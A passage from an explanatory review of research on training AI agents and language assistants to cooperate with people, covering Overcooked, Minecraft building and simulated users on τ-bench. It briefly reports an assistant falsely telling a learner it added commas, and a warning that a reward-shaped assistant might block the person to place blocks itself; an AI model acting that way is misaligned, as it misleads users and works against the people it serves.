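Carroll and colleagues raised an alternative explanation for their result. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations. If that is the only benefit, the clone doesn't need to resemble a person, and designers could use any sufficiently varied set of partners instead of recording people.

They thought this unlikely, because the population-trained agent should have been more robust than the self-play agent but failed in the same way. The joint planner also did badly, even though planners can cope with any situation by calculating a new plan each time. But a population of three is a weak test of variety. Strouse, McKee and colleagues point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that agents that practise with one another in a cooperative game tend to end up playing the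 same way.

Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could develop its own way of playing. They saved three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and one from the end of training. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. This method, which they call Fictitious Co-Play, uses no human data.

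In an online study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than a self-play agent and one trained with a clone of human players, and people strongly preferred it as a partner. But the researchers had recorded only five human games per kitchen, and they used half of that data for the practice clone. Carroll and colleagues had six to eight games per kitchen for theirs. The study shows that training with varied partners can beat training with a clone built from very little data, which is a common situation, but it is weaker evidence about training with a good human model.

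The kind of variety among practice partners also mattered. The next table shows the average number of soups delivered with a proxy human for each set of practice partners that Strouse and colleagues tested.

| Practice partners | Soups delivered |
|---|---|
| Separately trained agents at three skill levels | 10.6 |
| The same, with different network designs as well | 9.9 |
| Fully trained agents with different network designs | 7.0 |
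| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 |

Including unskilled partners more than doubled the score, while also adding different network designs made no clear difference. A half-trained agent is slow and makes mistakes, as people do, although it isn't a model of any particular person. Using varied partners may therefore work partly because they behave roughly like people.

### Stress tests for rare situations

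Average scores can also hide failures in rare situations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and the correct output for each. They wrote tests for situations where any sensible player would know what to do. In one, the partner is determined to deliver a soup and the agent is in the way, so the agent should move. In another, the partner has stopped playing, so the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

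They trained agents in four new kitchens, using 28 to 31 recorded human games for each, and tried three ways of making the agents more robust. The first was to use a hand-written human model that plans its tasks, pauses to think and sometimes makes poor moves. It was meant to behave sensibly even in situations missing from the recordings. The second was to have the agents practise with up to 20 clones, or larger numbers of hand-written models, instead of one. The third was to start practice games from positions that people had reached in the recordings.

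None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. The hand-written model, with its abilities set to the maximum, passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations, 95% of those that depended on the partner's behaviour, and 75% of those that required remembering what the partner had done, even though it had no such memory. The tests were therefore passable, and the agents trained by reinforcement learning had surprising gaps.

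Starting from recorded positions improved the test results, but average scores with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A designer looking only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust. Practising with several clones worked better than practising with one, but using several hand-written models usually made no difference or did harm. Knott and colleagues suspect that those partners differed so much that the agent couldn't learn to work with all of them.

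These results don't show which agents people would find most helpful. The researchers tried testing robustness with real players, but large differences between people hid the differences between agents. They argue for hand-written tests because a situation too rare to appear in a study of 60 people will still come up often for a system with a million users.

### Partners who want something else

Self-play agents, however varied, all try to maximise the game's score, so an agent trained with them may not learn to work with people who have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice. Every practice partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play made onion soup. When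 a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners added onions and ruined it.

Yu and colleagues generated practice partners with hidden rewards. Each hidden reward gave random positive or negative weights to several events, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. The researchers trained each of these biased partners alongside an agent that pursued the real score, then kept a set whose event counts differed as much as possible. The final agent practised with 36 partners, half of them biased and half ordinary.

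They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can produce it. This is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone is compatible with every reward. The ambiguity does no harm here because the hidden reward is used only to generate behaviour, not to infer what a real player wants. In practice, though, the method covers only biases that the designer's list of events can express.

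The new agent had its largest lead with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. It averaged 278 points, while agents trained with three other sets of varied partners averaged 16 to 23. With clones of human players in the original kitchens, the new agent was level with the best of the others or only slightly better. Yu and colleagues argue that clones imitate only a narrow range of what people do, so tests with them can miss the differences that matter.

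Sixty volunteers then played, divided into five groups with one kitchen each. They began with free play, doing whatever they liked, and ranked the agents by helpfulness. The new agent was the clear favourite. When the researchers then asked for the highest possible score, all the agents did about equally well in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. The new agent did better in Counter Circuit and in a kitchen called Many Orders, where it averaged 383 points and the others averaged 317 to 324.

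In Distant Tomato, the new agent was the only one that correctly added a tomato to a tomato soup the person had begun. It also added wrong ingredients about half as often as the others. These results support modelling bias explicitly, but none of the agents that people played with had learned from human data. The new agent also played for the game's score, so it helped people who favoured tomatoes only because spoiling their soup would have lost points. To help someone who wants tomato soup for its own sake, an assistant would have to learn that preference rather than just work around it.

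### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to test the variety explanation, by training a single agent to play in any kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, but the kitchens kept changing.

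A simple game shows why varying the layout during training might help agents work with new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must each reach a different green square. In a fixed grid, two self-play agents might settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. If the starting points and green squares keep moving, no such rule works for long, so the agents have to respond to where their partner is going. Jha and colleagues' agent scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 with partners it hadn't met, in a grid it hadn't practised on.

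With real people in *Overcooked*, it outscored agents that had practised with varied partners in one kitchen, and people rated it the most cooperative of the agents tested. This supports the idea that self-play fails partly because its training is too narrow, and that imitating people isn't the only way to fix it.

Agents trained in varied kitchens can still keep some arbitrary habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents on a task with two goals, where both players must go to the same one. An agent trained like Jha and colleagues' agent coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had practised with varied partners as well as varied positions.

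Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to play *Overcooked* without showing it any humans. They first trained six self-play agents on many kitchens and saved versions of each at three skill levels. The final agent then practised with these partners in many kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do, so it in effect learned a human model.

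In a study reported in November 2026, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never practised in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically for the one they played in.

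The agent's internal state contained an estimate of its partner's skill, which loosely matched how much *Overcooked* experience people said they had. With simulated partners, the agent adjusted its behaviour to their skill. If one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two, the agent tended to use the nearer pot with a skilled partner, who would probably bring the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it finished the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

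The new agent succeeded even though its practice partners were less varied than those of a rival method, CoMeDi, which seeks out players who work badly together. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the practice partners in each method disagreed about what to do in the same situation. CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43, and the new agent's scored 0.30. The agents also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much partner variety is ideal, but it is evidence against the view that more is always better.

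Removing the prediction task also lowered the agent's scores with other AI agents. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested prediction with real partners, using an agent that follows a readable tree of decision rules derived from a language model. If the agent predicts that the person will deliver a finished soup, for instance, it can start on the onions for the next one. In all five original kitchens, the version that predicted its partner's behaviour and explicitly based its actions on the prediction had the highest average score, and the version with no prediction had the lowest.

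### A little human data with a lot of variety

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly and then combined them. Their neural network has two parts. An encoder summarises a recorded game as a short list of numbers that describes the player's style, and a decoder uses those numbers to reproduce the player's moves. Choosing new numbers creates a new practice partner. The list resembles the latent vector in Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution, but the network learns from recorded games instead of a reward function.

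The recordings can be of people, simulated agents or both. To combine them, the researchers first trained the network on many games between simulated agents, then adjusted it using a small set of human games. They encoded the human games, averaged the encodings, and drew practice partners from around that average. They used the human games in this way to identify which part of the variety in the simulated games was relevant.

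Eighty people played one-minute games with nine different agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with tomatoes as well as onions, where one wrong ingredient could ruin a soup. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with an ordinary clone of human players beat all three agents that had practised directly with varied simulated partners, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found.

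The combined method did better still, scoring 60% more than the best existing method in Counter Circuit and 43% more in the harder kitchen. Fitting the network to human games alone improved on the ordinary clone in only one of the two kitchens, so the simulated games also helped.

The network couldn't fill a gap in its training data. CoMeDi had produced no practice partners that used tomatoes, because a tomato player and an onion player can ruin a game together, and the method avoids such pairs. The network trained on those partners never generated a tomato player either.

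Together, these studies are good evidence that realism matters. If a clone helped only by adding random variety, sets of 20 or more deliberately varied partners should have matched it in the harder kitchen, but they didn't. The studies also show that Carroll and colleagues underestimated variety, since agents trained without human data can now work well with strangers. Zhang and colleagues didn't include an agent trained on human data, so their study doesn't show whether a few dozen recorded games would improve the best of these agents further. Most of the evidence also comes from pairs of one person and one agent playing a short game, although *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes teams of two people and one agent.

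### Helping someone build an unknown house

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues has a harder task than an *Overcooked* partner because it isn't given the goal. The person can see the target house, but the assistant can see only the blocks and the person's actions. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Each player can move, place a block or break one. The pair gains a point for every correct placement or removal and loses one for every mistake.

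With more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, the assistant can't keep a separate probability for each and apply Bayes' rule. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a model trained to imitate people as the partner. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The simulated person placed or broke about 200 blocks when working alone and 203 with this assistant. After much tuning, the number fell only to 191.

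One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, which made it more active. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the aim of the game, so it can calculate what each move leads to. An assistant can't calculate this because the reward and the person's next action both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts both. It estimates the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and of each action the person might take next.

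The search then repeats these steps many times:

1. Choose a promising action for the assistant.
2. Draw an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the points by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Continue from there until the search reaches a new situation, estimate how well the rest of the game will go, and use the result to update the value of the actions that led there.

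Suppose the network is 90% sure that a wall block belongs in a certain position. Placing it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8 points on average. At 50%, the average is 0. So the assistant can start on the parts it is sure about and leave the rest until the person's actions reveal more. For example, after watching someone outline the foundation, it digs out the inside.

The human model affects all of this through the training data. The network learns to predict houses from simulated games in which the human model plays the person, so its predictions approximate the posterior that Bayes' rule would give under that model. If real people make a mistake that the human model never makes, nothing in the training data teaches the network to treat it as a mistake.

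AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when working with the same cloned partner that PPO had failed to help, and it reduced the partner's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had learned to make good choices without it.

### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned only from the reward, one trained with PPO to be approximately Boltzmann-rational and the other trained with AlphaZero to build as well as possible. Three were clones, trained to imitate recordings of people building alone, with a helper, or both. The other three each combined one of the clones with a search for high-scoring moves, using a method called piKL.

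The next table shows how well four of the models predicted people building alone, and how fast they built. Cross-entropy is the average log loss on people's actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with search, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
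| Real people | – | 80% |

If the scores use natural logarithms, the clone typically gave the right action a probability of about 15%, and the PPO model gave it about 5 in a million. But the clone built only half as much as people did, because its errors compounded. Adding search corrected this with little loss of accuracy. Putting more weight on the reward made the model build faster than people and predict them less well, while putting more weight on the clone made it build too slowly.

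The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight to find out which models produced the most helpful assistants. The poor results for the two reward-based models are useful evidence against assuming that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational, but the partners in these tests were simulated. Six of the eight partners had learned from the same recordings of five people, so the test favours assistants trained on those recordings.

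### What real builders gained

Sixteen people then took part in a live study. Each built one house five times, starting with a practice round alone. In the other four rounds, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and once with an experienced human player who couldn't see the target house. The order of these four rounds varied so that practice wouldn't favour any one condition, and participants weren't told which assistant they had.

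People needed significantly fewer placing and breaking actions with AssistanceZero than on their own (p < 0.05, in a one-sided test). They also rated each helper from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove others. The imitating assistant was a weak comparison because it had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve it.

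The version of AssistanceZero that participants used was trained with the clone that includes search. Its success shows that a human model built from recordings of five people can produce an assistant that helps other people build houses it has never seen. But no participants played with an assistant trained on a Boltzmann-like human model, so the evidence that this assumption leads to worse help in Minecraft comes only from the simulations. Participants could also see a blueprint of the finished house. An assistant has more to work out when people are unsure what they want or change their minds halfway through.

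## Language assistants trained and tested on simulated users

The Minecraft assistant could watch someone build, but a language assistant may have only one typed request. If the request is for a blog post about learning a language as an adult, the assistant has to guess the audience, length and tone. Its guesses depend on assumptions about people, which its developers rarely write down as a formula with a β. The language model picks up some of these assumptions from its training text. Others come from simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person in conversation. Developers use them because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect. An assistant trained by talking to a simulated user learns to suit that user, much as a self-play agent learns to suit its copies, so the simulated user acts as the assistant's model of human behaviour.

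### What language models expect of people

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models to predict people's choices in a large set of recorded choices between gambles, or to choose as a person would. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people always take the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did. An assistant that expects people to choose this way would wrongly predict that they take the gamble over the certain $100 in Kwon and colleagues' example.

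The researchers also asked the models to infer someone's preferences from their choices, and the models agreed closely with human observers. That isn't very reassuring, because human observers also expect other people to be more rational than they are, as Gershman and colleagues found with habits. A model trained on human writing may learn what people believe about one another rather than how they behave.

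Those five models are now several generations old, and newer ones may have different expectations. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which an assistant told an English learner it had added missing commas, but its corrected sentences didn't contain them. The real user thanked it and moved on. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, all three pointed out the inconsistency. They made a similar error to the older models by playing a more careful reader than the real user was, though one conversation can't show how common this is.

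### Simulated customers and real ones

Many researchers test customer-service agents on τ-bench, a set of 165 tasks about airline bookings and retail orders. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent can't see. The agent can look up and change records in a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the same tasks with 451 people in place of the simulated customer. They used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout and compared the people with 31 simulated users. The next table shows how often certain features appeared in messages from people and from GPT-4o as the customer.

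| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted these features with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages are approximate. The simulated customers also tended to give more details at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one might start with a full name, email address, order number and date. When the agent made things difficult, real customers sometimes complained angrily, but simulated ones were more likely to politely try another approach.

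These habits make the agent's job easier, because it rarely has to draw out missing information or deal with an annoyed customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulators would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but would see about 36 with people.

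Four of the simulators were specialised models trained to imitate users or to behave more like people. The agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One simulator, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A success rate close to the rate with people is therefore weak evidence of realism, since a simulator could be both too cooperative and bad at explaining its request, and the two errors could cancel out.

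Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. It covers four kinds of conversational behaviour, how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matched its rate with people at each level of difficulty, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

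Better instructions did not easily fix the problem either. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Simulated ratings

Developers also use simulated users to judge how well a conversation went. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked people how efficient the agent was, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's range, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

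The results of the program that checks the database often differed from people's judgements too. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Either can be wrong, since the program marks a good solution as a failure if its designers didn't expect it, and a customer may not know that the agent has changed the wrong record. But an agent trained only on the program's results would learn little about what makes people want to use it again.

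### The same agent with different customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of simulator can change an agent's score. They used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models may have seen the benchmark during training, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from how well each model plays a customer.

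The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent failed in all five runs to those it completed in all five.

The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. Tasks that always failed with the simulated customer succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded in three out of five simulated runs succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The gap between simulated and real success, averaged over the six levels, was 15.1 percentage points.

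The task selection probably exaggerates the gap at the extremes. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. This can't easily explain the differences between groups of people, though, because everyone's tasks came from the same set.

The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34.

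| Group | Success rate | Average gap from simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was, after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap from the simulated customer was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers. The dialect difference in success was largest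 among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

The agent therefore worked less well for some people, and a test with one simulated customer would not have shown this. A single simulated success rate of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

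Simulated tests can also lead developers to focus on the wrong faults. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer looking at the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, although many real failures began with a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. Some of those human errors may come from the experiment, because people following someone else's instructions can forget a detail they'd remember if the order were their own.

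### Whether a realistic user trains a better assistant

A simulator that gives misleading test results might still be good enough for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by building several assistants that differed only in the simulated user used in training.

Every assistant started as the same small language model, with 3 billion parameters. In each practice conversation, the simulated user had a goal that was hidden from the assistant, such as rewriting a text concisely. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which were given the goal, scored the conversation from 0 to 10. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

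The researchers built all the main simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was told to play a user with a given goal, which is the method most developers use. A second version opened each conversation with a real person's first message and then continued by itself. A third was given a random personality, such as an impatient one. The researchers trained the last version with the conversational equivalent of behaviour cloning, fine-tuning it on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

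The assistants were tested in two ways. The first test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations, each with a checklist that language models used to judge the assistant's next reply. In the second, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five rounds, picked the better one each time, and continued from it. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one, so 50% means training made no difference.

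| Simulated user in training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with a random personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with people, the assistant trained on ordinary role-play did not measurably improve on the original. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate against the original was 46.5% to 54.9%. For the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, the interval was 54.3% to 61.8%, and it beat the role-play-trained assistant in 57.3% of direct comparisons. These gains are moderate, as people still preferred the original assistant's reply about four times in ten. They often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and aware of the context, but some found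 it too long-winded when they wanted a brief reply.

This is the most direct evidence that a more accurate human model leads to a more helpful language assistant, because the researchers held everything else constant and real people judged the results. But those people tested the assistants only on writing, where the advantage was likely to be large. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items for creative writing than the one trained with simple role-play. In mathematics and coding, the difference wasn't statistically significant. A user's reactions probably matter less when there is one correct answer. The assistants were also very small by current standards, and a stronger model may depend less on the simulated user it trains with.

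The failure of the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator would have been easy to miss. When Suh and colleagues tested it with that same simulator, it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. In longer conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, an assistant trained on role-play fell further behind at each turn. Agents in *Overcooked* likewise did well with their practice partners and badly with strangers.

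Realism and variety are as hard to separate here as they were in *Overcooked*. Random personalities made the role-playing simulator more varied and produced a better assistant, but fine-tuning the simulator produced a better one still. Larger fine-tuned simulators predicted real users' messages better, and the assistant trained with the largest, which had 32 billion parameters, beat the original 75.0% of the time on WildBench. Using a larger and more capable model for role-play brought no significant gain. This suggests that the improvement comes from how well the simulator matches people rather than how fluently it writes.

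The result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that UserLM-8B was a poor simulated customer, since Suh and colleagues followed UserLM's method of fine-tuning on users' messages. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. WildChat shows how people talk to a chatbot about their own goals, which is what the writing study needed. It has few examples of people following a page of instructions about someone else's airline booking, so a model of people can be accurate in one setting and poor in another.

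### MIMESIS and the missing live test

MIMESIS is a simulated user intended to handle both chat and tasks. Its developers first trained it to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. They then taught it to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies.

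The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. One task rewarded the simulator for showing 13 habits that a language model had identified in the same conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, and declining to answer a clarifying question. The reward was higher if the simulator showed the habit naturally and at a suitable moment, and was halved if it described the habit instead of acting it out.

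Phan and colleagues compared the simulator with recordings of people. They also tested an agent trained with the simulator, but not with live users.

| Test | Standard of comparison | Result for MIMESIS | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour over a whole conversation | Recorded chats with people | 94.0 | 80.6 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Behaviour as a customer on τ-bench | Recorded human customers | 80.2 | 76.7 (GPT-5.5) |
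| Performance of an agent trained with the simulator | Nine other simulated users | 29.5 | 26.1 (agent trained with GPT-5.5) |

The first two results are good evidence that MIMESIS resembles recorded users more closely than general-purpose models do. However, an earlier specialised simulator, Osim-8B, scored slightly higher on the second test, at 80.4. In a separate test, a language model tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones. With MIMESIS, its accuracy was still 38.7 percentage points away from chance, so the imitation is far from perfect.

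The third result is that the trained agent did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Adding feedback based on the simulator's private thoughts raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators also did best with people, which gives some reason to hope that these gains would carry over to people too. But that study compared small writing assistants, and all nine simulators here could share faults that people don't have.

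The researchers also argue that MIMESIS more accurately reflects how difficult real customers are. They report that an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real customers on τ-bench, compared with 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the customer. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the MIMESIS team reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the stronger agent, which would probably have done better with real customers too. A simulator that kept the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate near 63.6% might then be more difficult than real people.

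One of the team's own examples shows a simulator overdoing a human trait. The task was to play a private person who wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then provided them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details without hesitation. MIMESIS kept refusing to identify itself, then asked the agent to transfer it to someone else. An agent that practised with too many simulated customers like this might learn to give up on people who only want to know why it needs their details.

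### Calculating the value of a question

Instead of learning from practice when to ask for more information, an assistant can use a user model to work it out during the conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that does this. It treats the conversation as an assistance game in which only the user knows what they mean. Before each reply, the system takes four steps:

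1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. The system drafts an answer and estimates how useful it would be under each meaning. The average is the value of answering now.
3. For each question it might ask, it simulates the reply of a user with each meaning, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and estimates its value.
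4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of answering now.

The value of asking is therefore:

value of asking = average value of the answer given after the user's reply − cost of the question and reply

For example, suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning the 1947 film. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and asking a clarifying question and getting a reply lowers the score by 0.1. For simplicity, the assistant can name only one actor.

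Answering now is worth 0.6. Asking which film the user means is worth 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, so the assistant should ask. Asking whether the user is doing a quiz might reveal something about them, but it wouldn't change the answer, so it is worth only 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. This is why Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer their method to one that asks whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction also lowers the score by 0.1. The assistant can name Gwenn straight away and, in the 40% of cases where that is wrong, try again after the correction. The expected score is then 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.96, which is slightly better than asking first.

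The researchers tested REVOIR with simulated users on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it was given examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

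On the factual questions, REVOIR also relied on corrections when they were available. With a small language model and a medium limit on message length, its questions per conversation fell from 4.4 to 2.2, alongside 1.3 corrections. Ordinary reasoning models were less adaptable. When allowed more reasoning, they tended to ask fewer questions, and their accuracy didn't steadily improve.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by giving several answers at once. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. With that model, answers like this scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. The strategy works for a list of actors, but not for a physical task such as cooking breakfast, where an assistant can't reasonably make several versions to avoid asking what the user wants.

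### When the user doesn't match the model

REVOIR's internal user model was never identical to the simulated user in the tests. On the factual questions, the researchers generally used different language models and prompts for the two. They also increased the mismatch by having the simulated user brush off one question in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's advantages largely remained, and its accuracy with the small model held up when they raised the rate of such replies to as high as nine in ten.

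This kind of mismatch is mild because an empty reply wastes time but doesn't mislead the assistant. In the film example, the assistant is still 60% sure after an empty reply and has lost only 0.1. Asking remains worthwhile unless the user gives empty replies to more than three quarters of questions.

A consistent misunderstanding is more harmful. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user means the original film or the remake, and everyone who wants the 1994 film grew up with it and thinks it is the original. They all answer "the original", and the assistant names Gwenn. It is right 60% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked, so the question is worth 0.5 rather than the 0.9 the assistant calculated. The assistant is also now certain of its answer. It could have asked whether the film was in black and white if its model had included this misunderstanding. The researchers didn't test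 REVOIR with a user who makes a consistent mistake.

REVOIR's estimate of how often users will correct it also depends on its user model. To save computing time, it estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its leading guess, which assumes that the user corrects every wrong answer. In the film example, this chance is 40%, but if users notice fewer than about 83% of wrong answers, answering first is worth less than asking.

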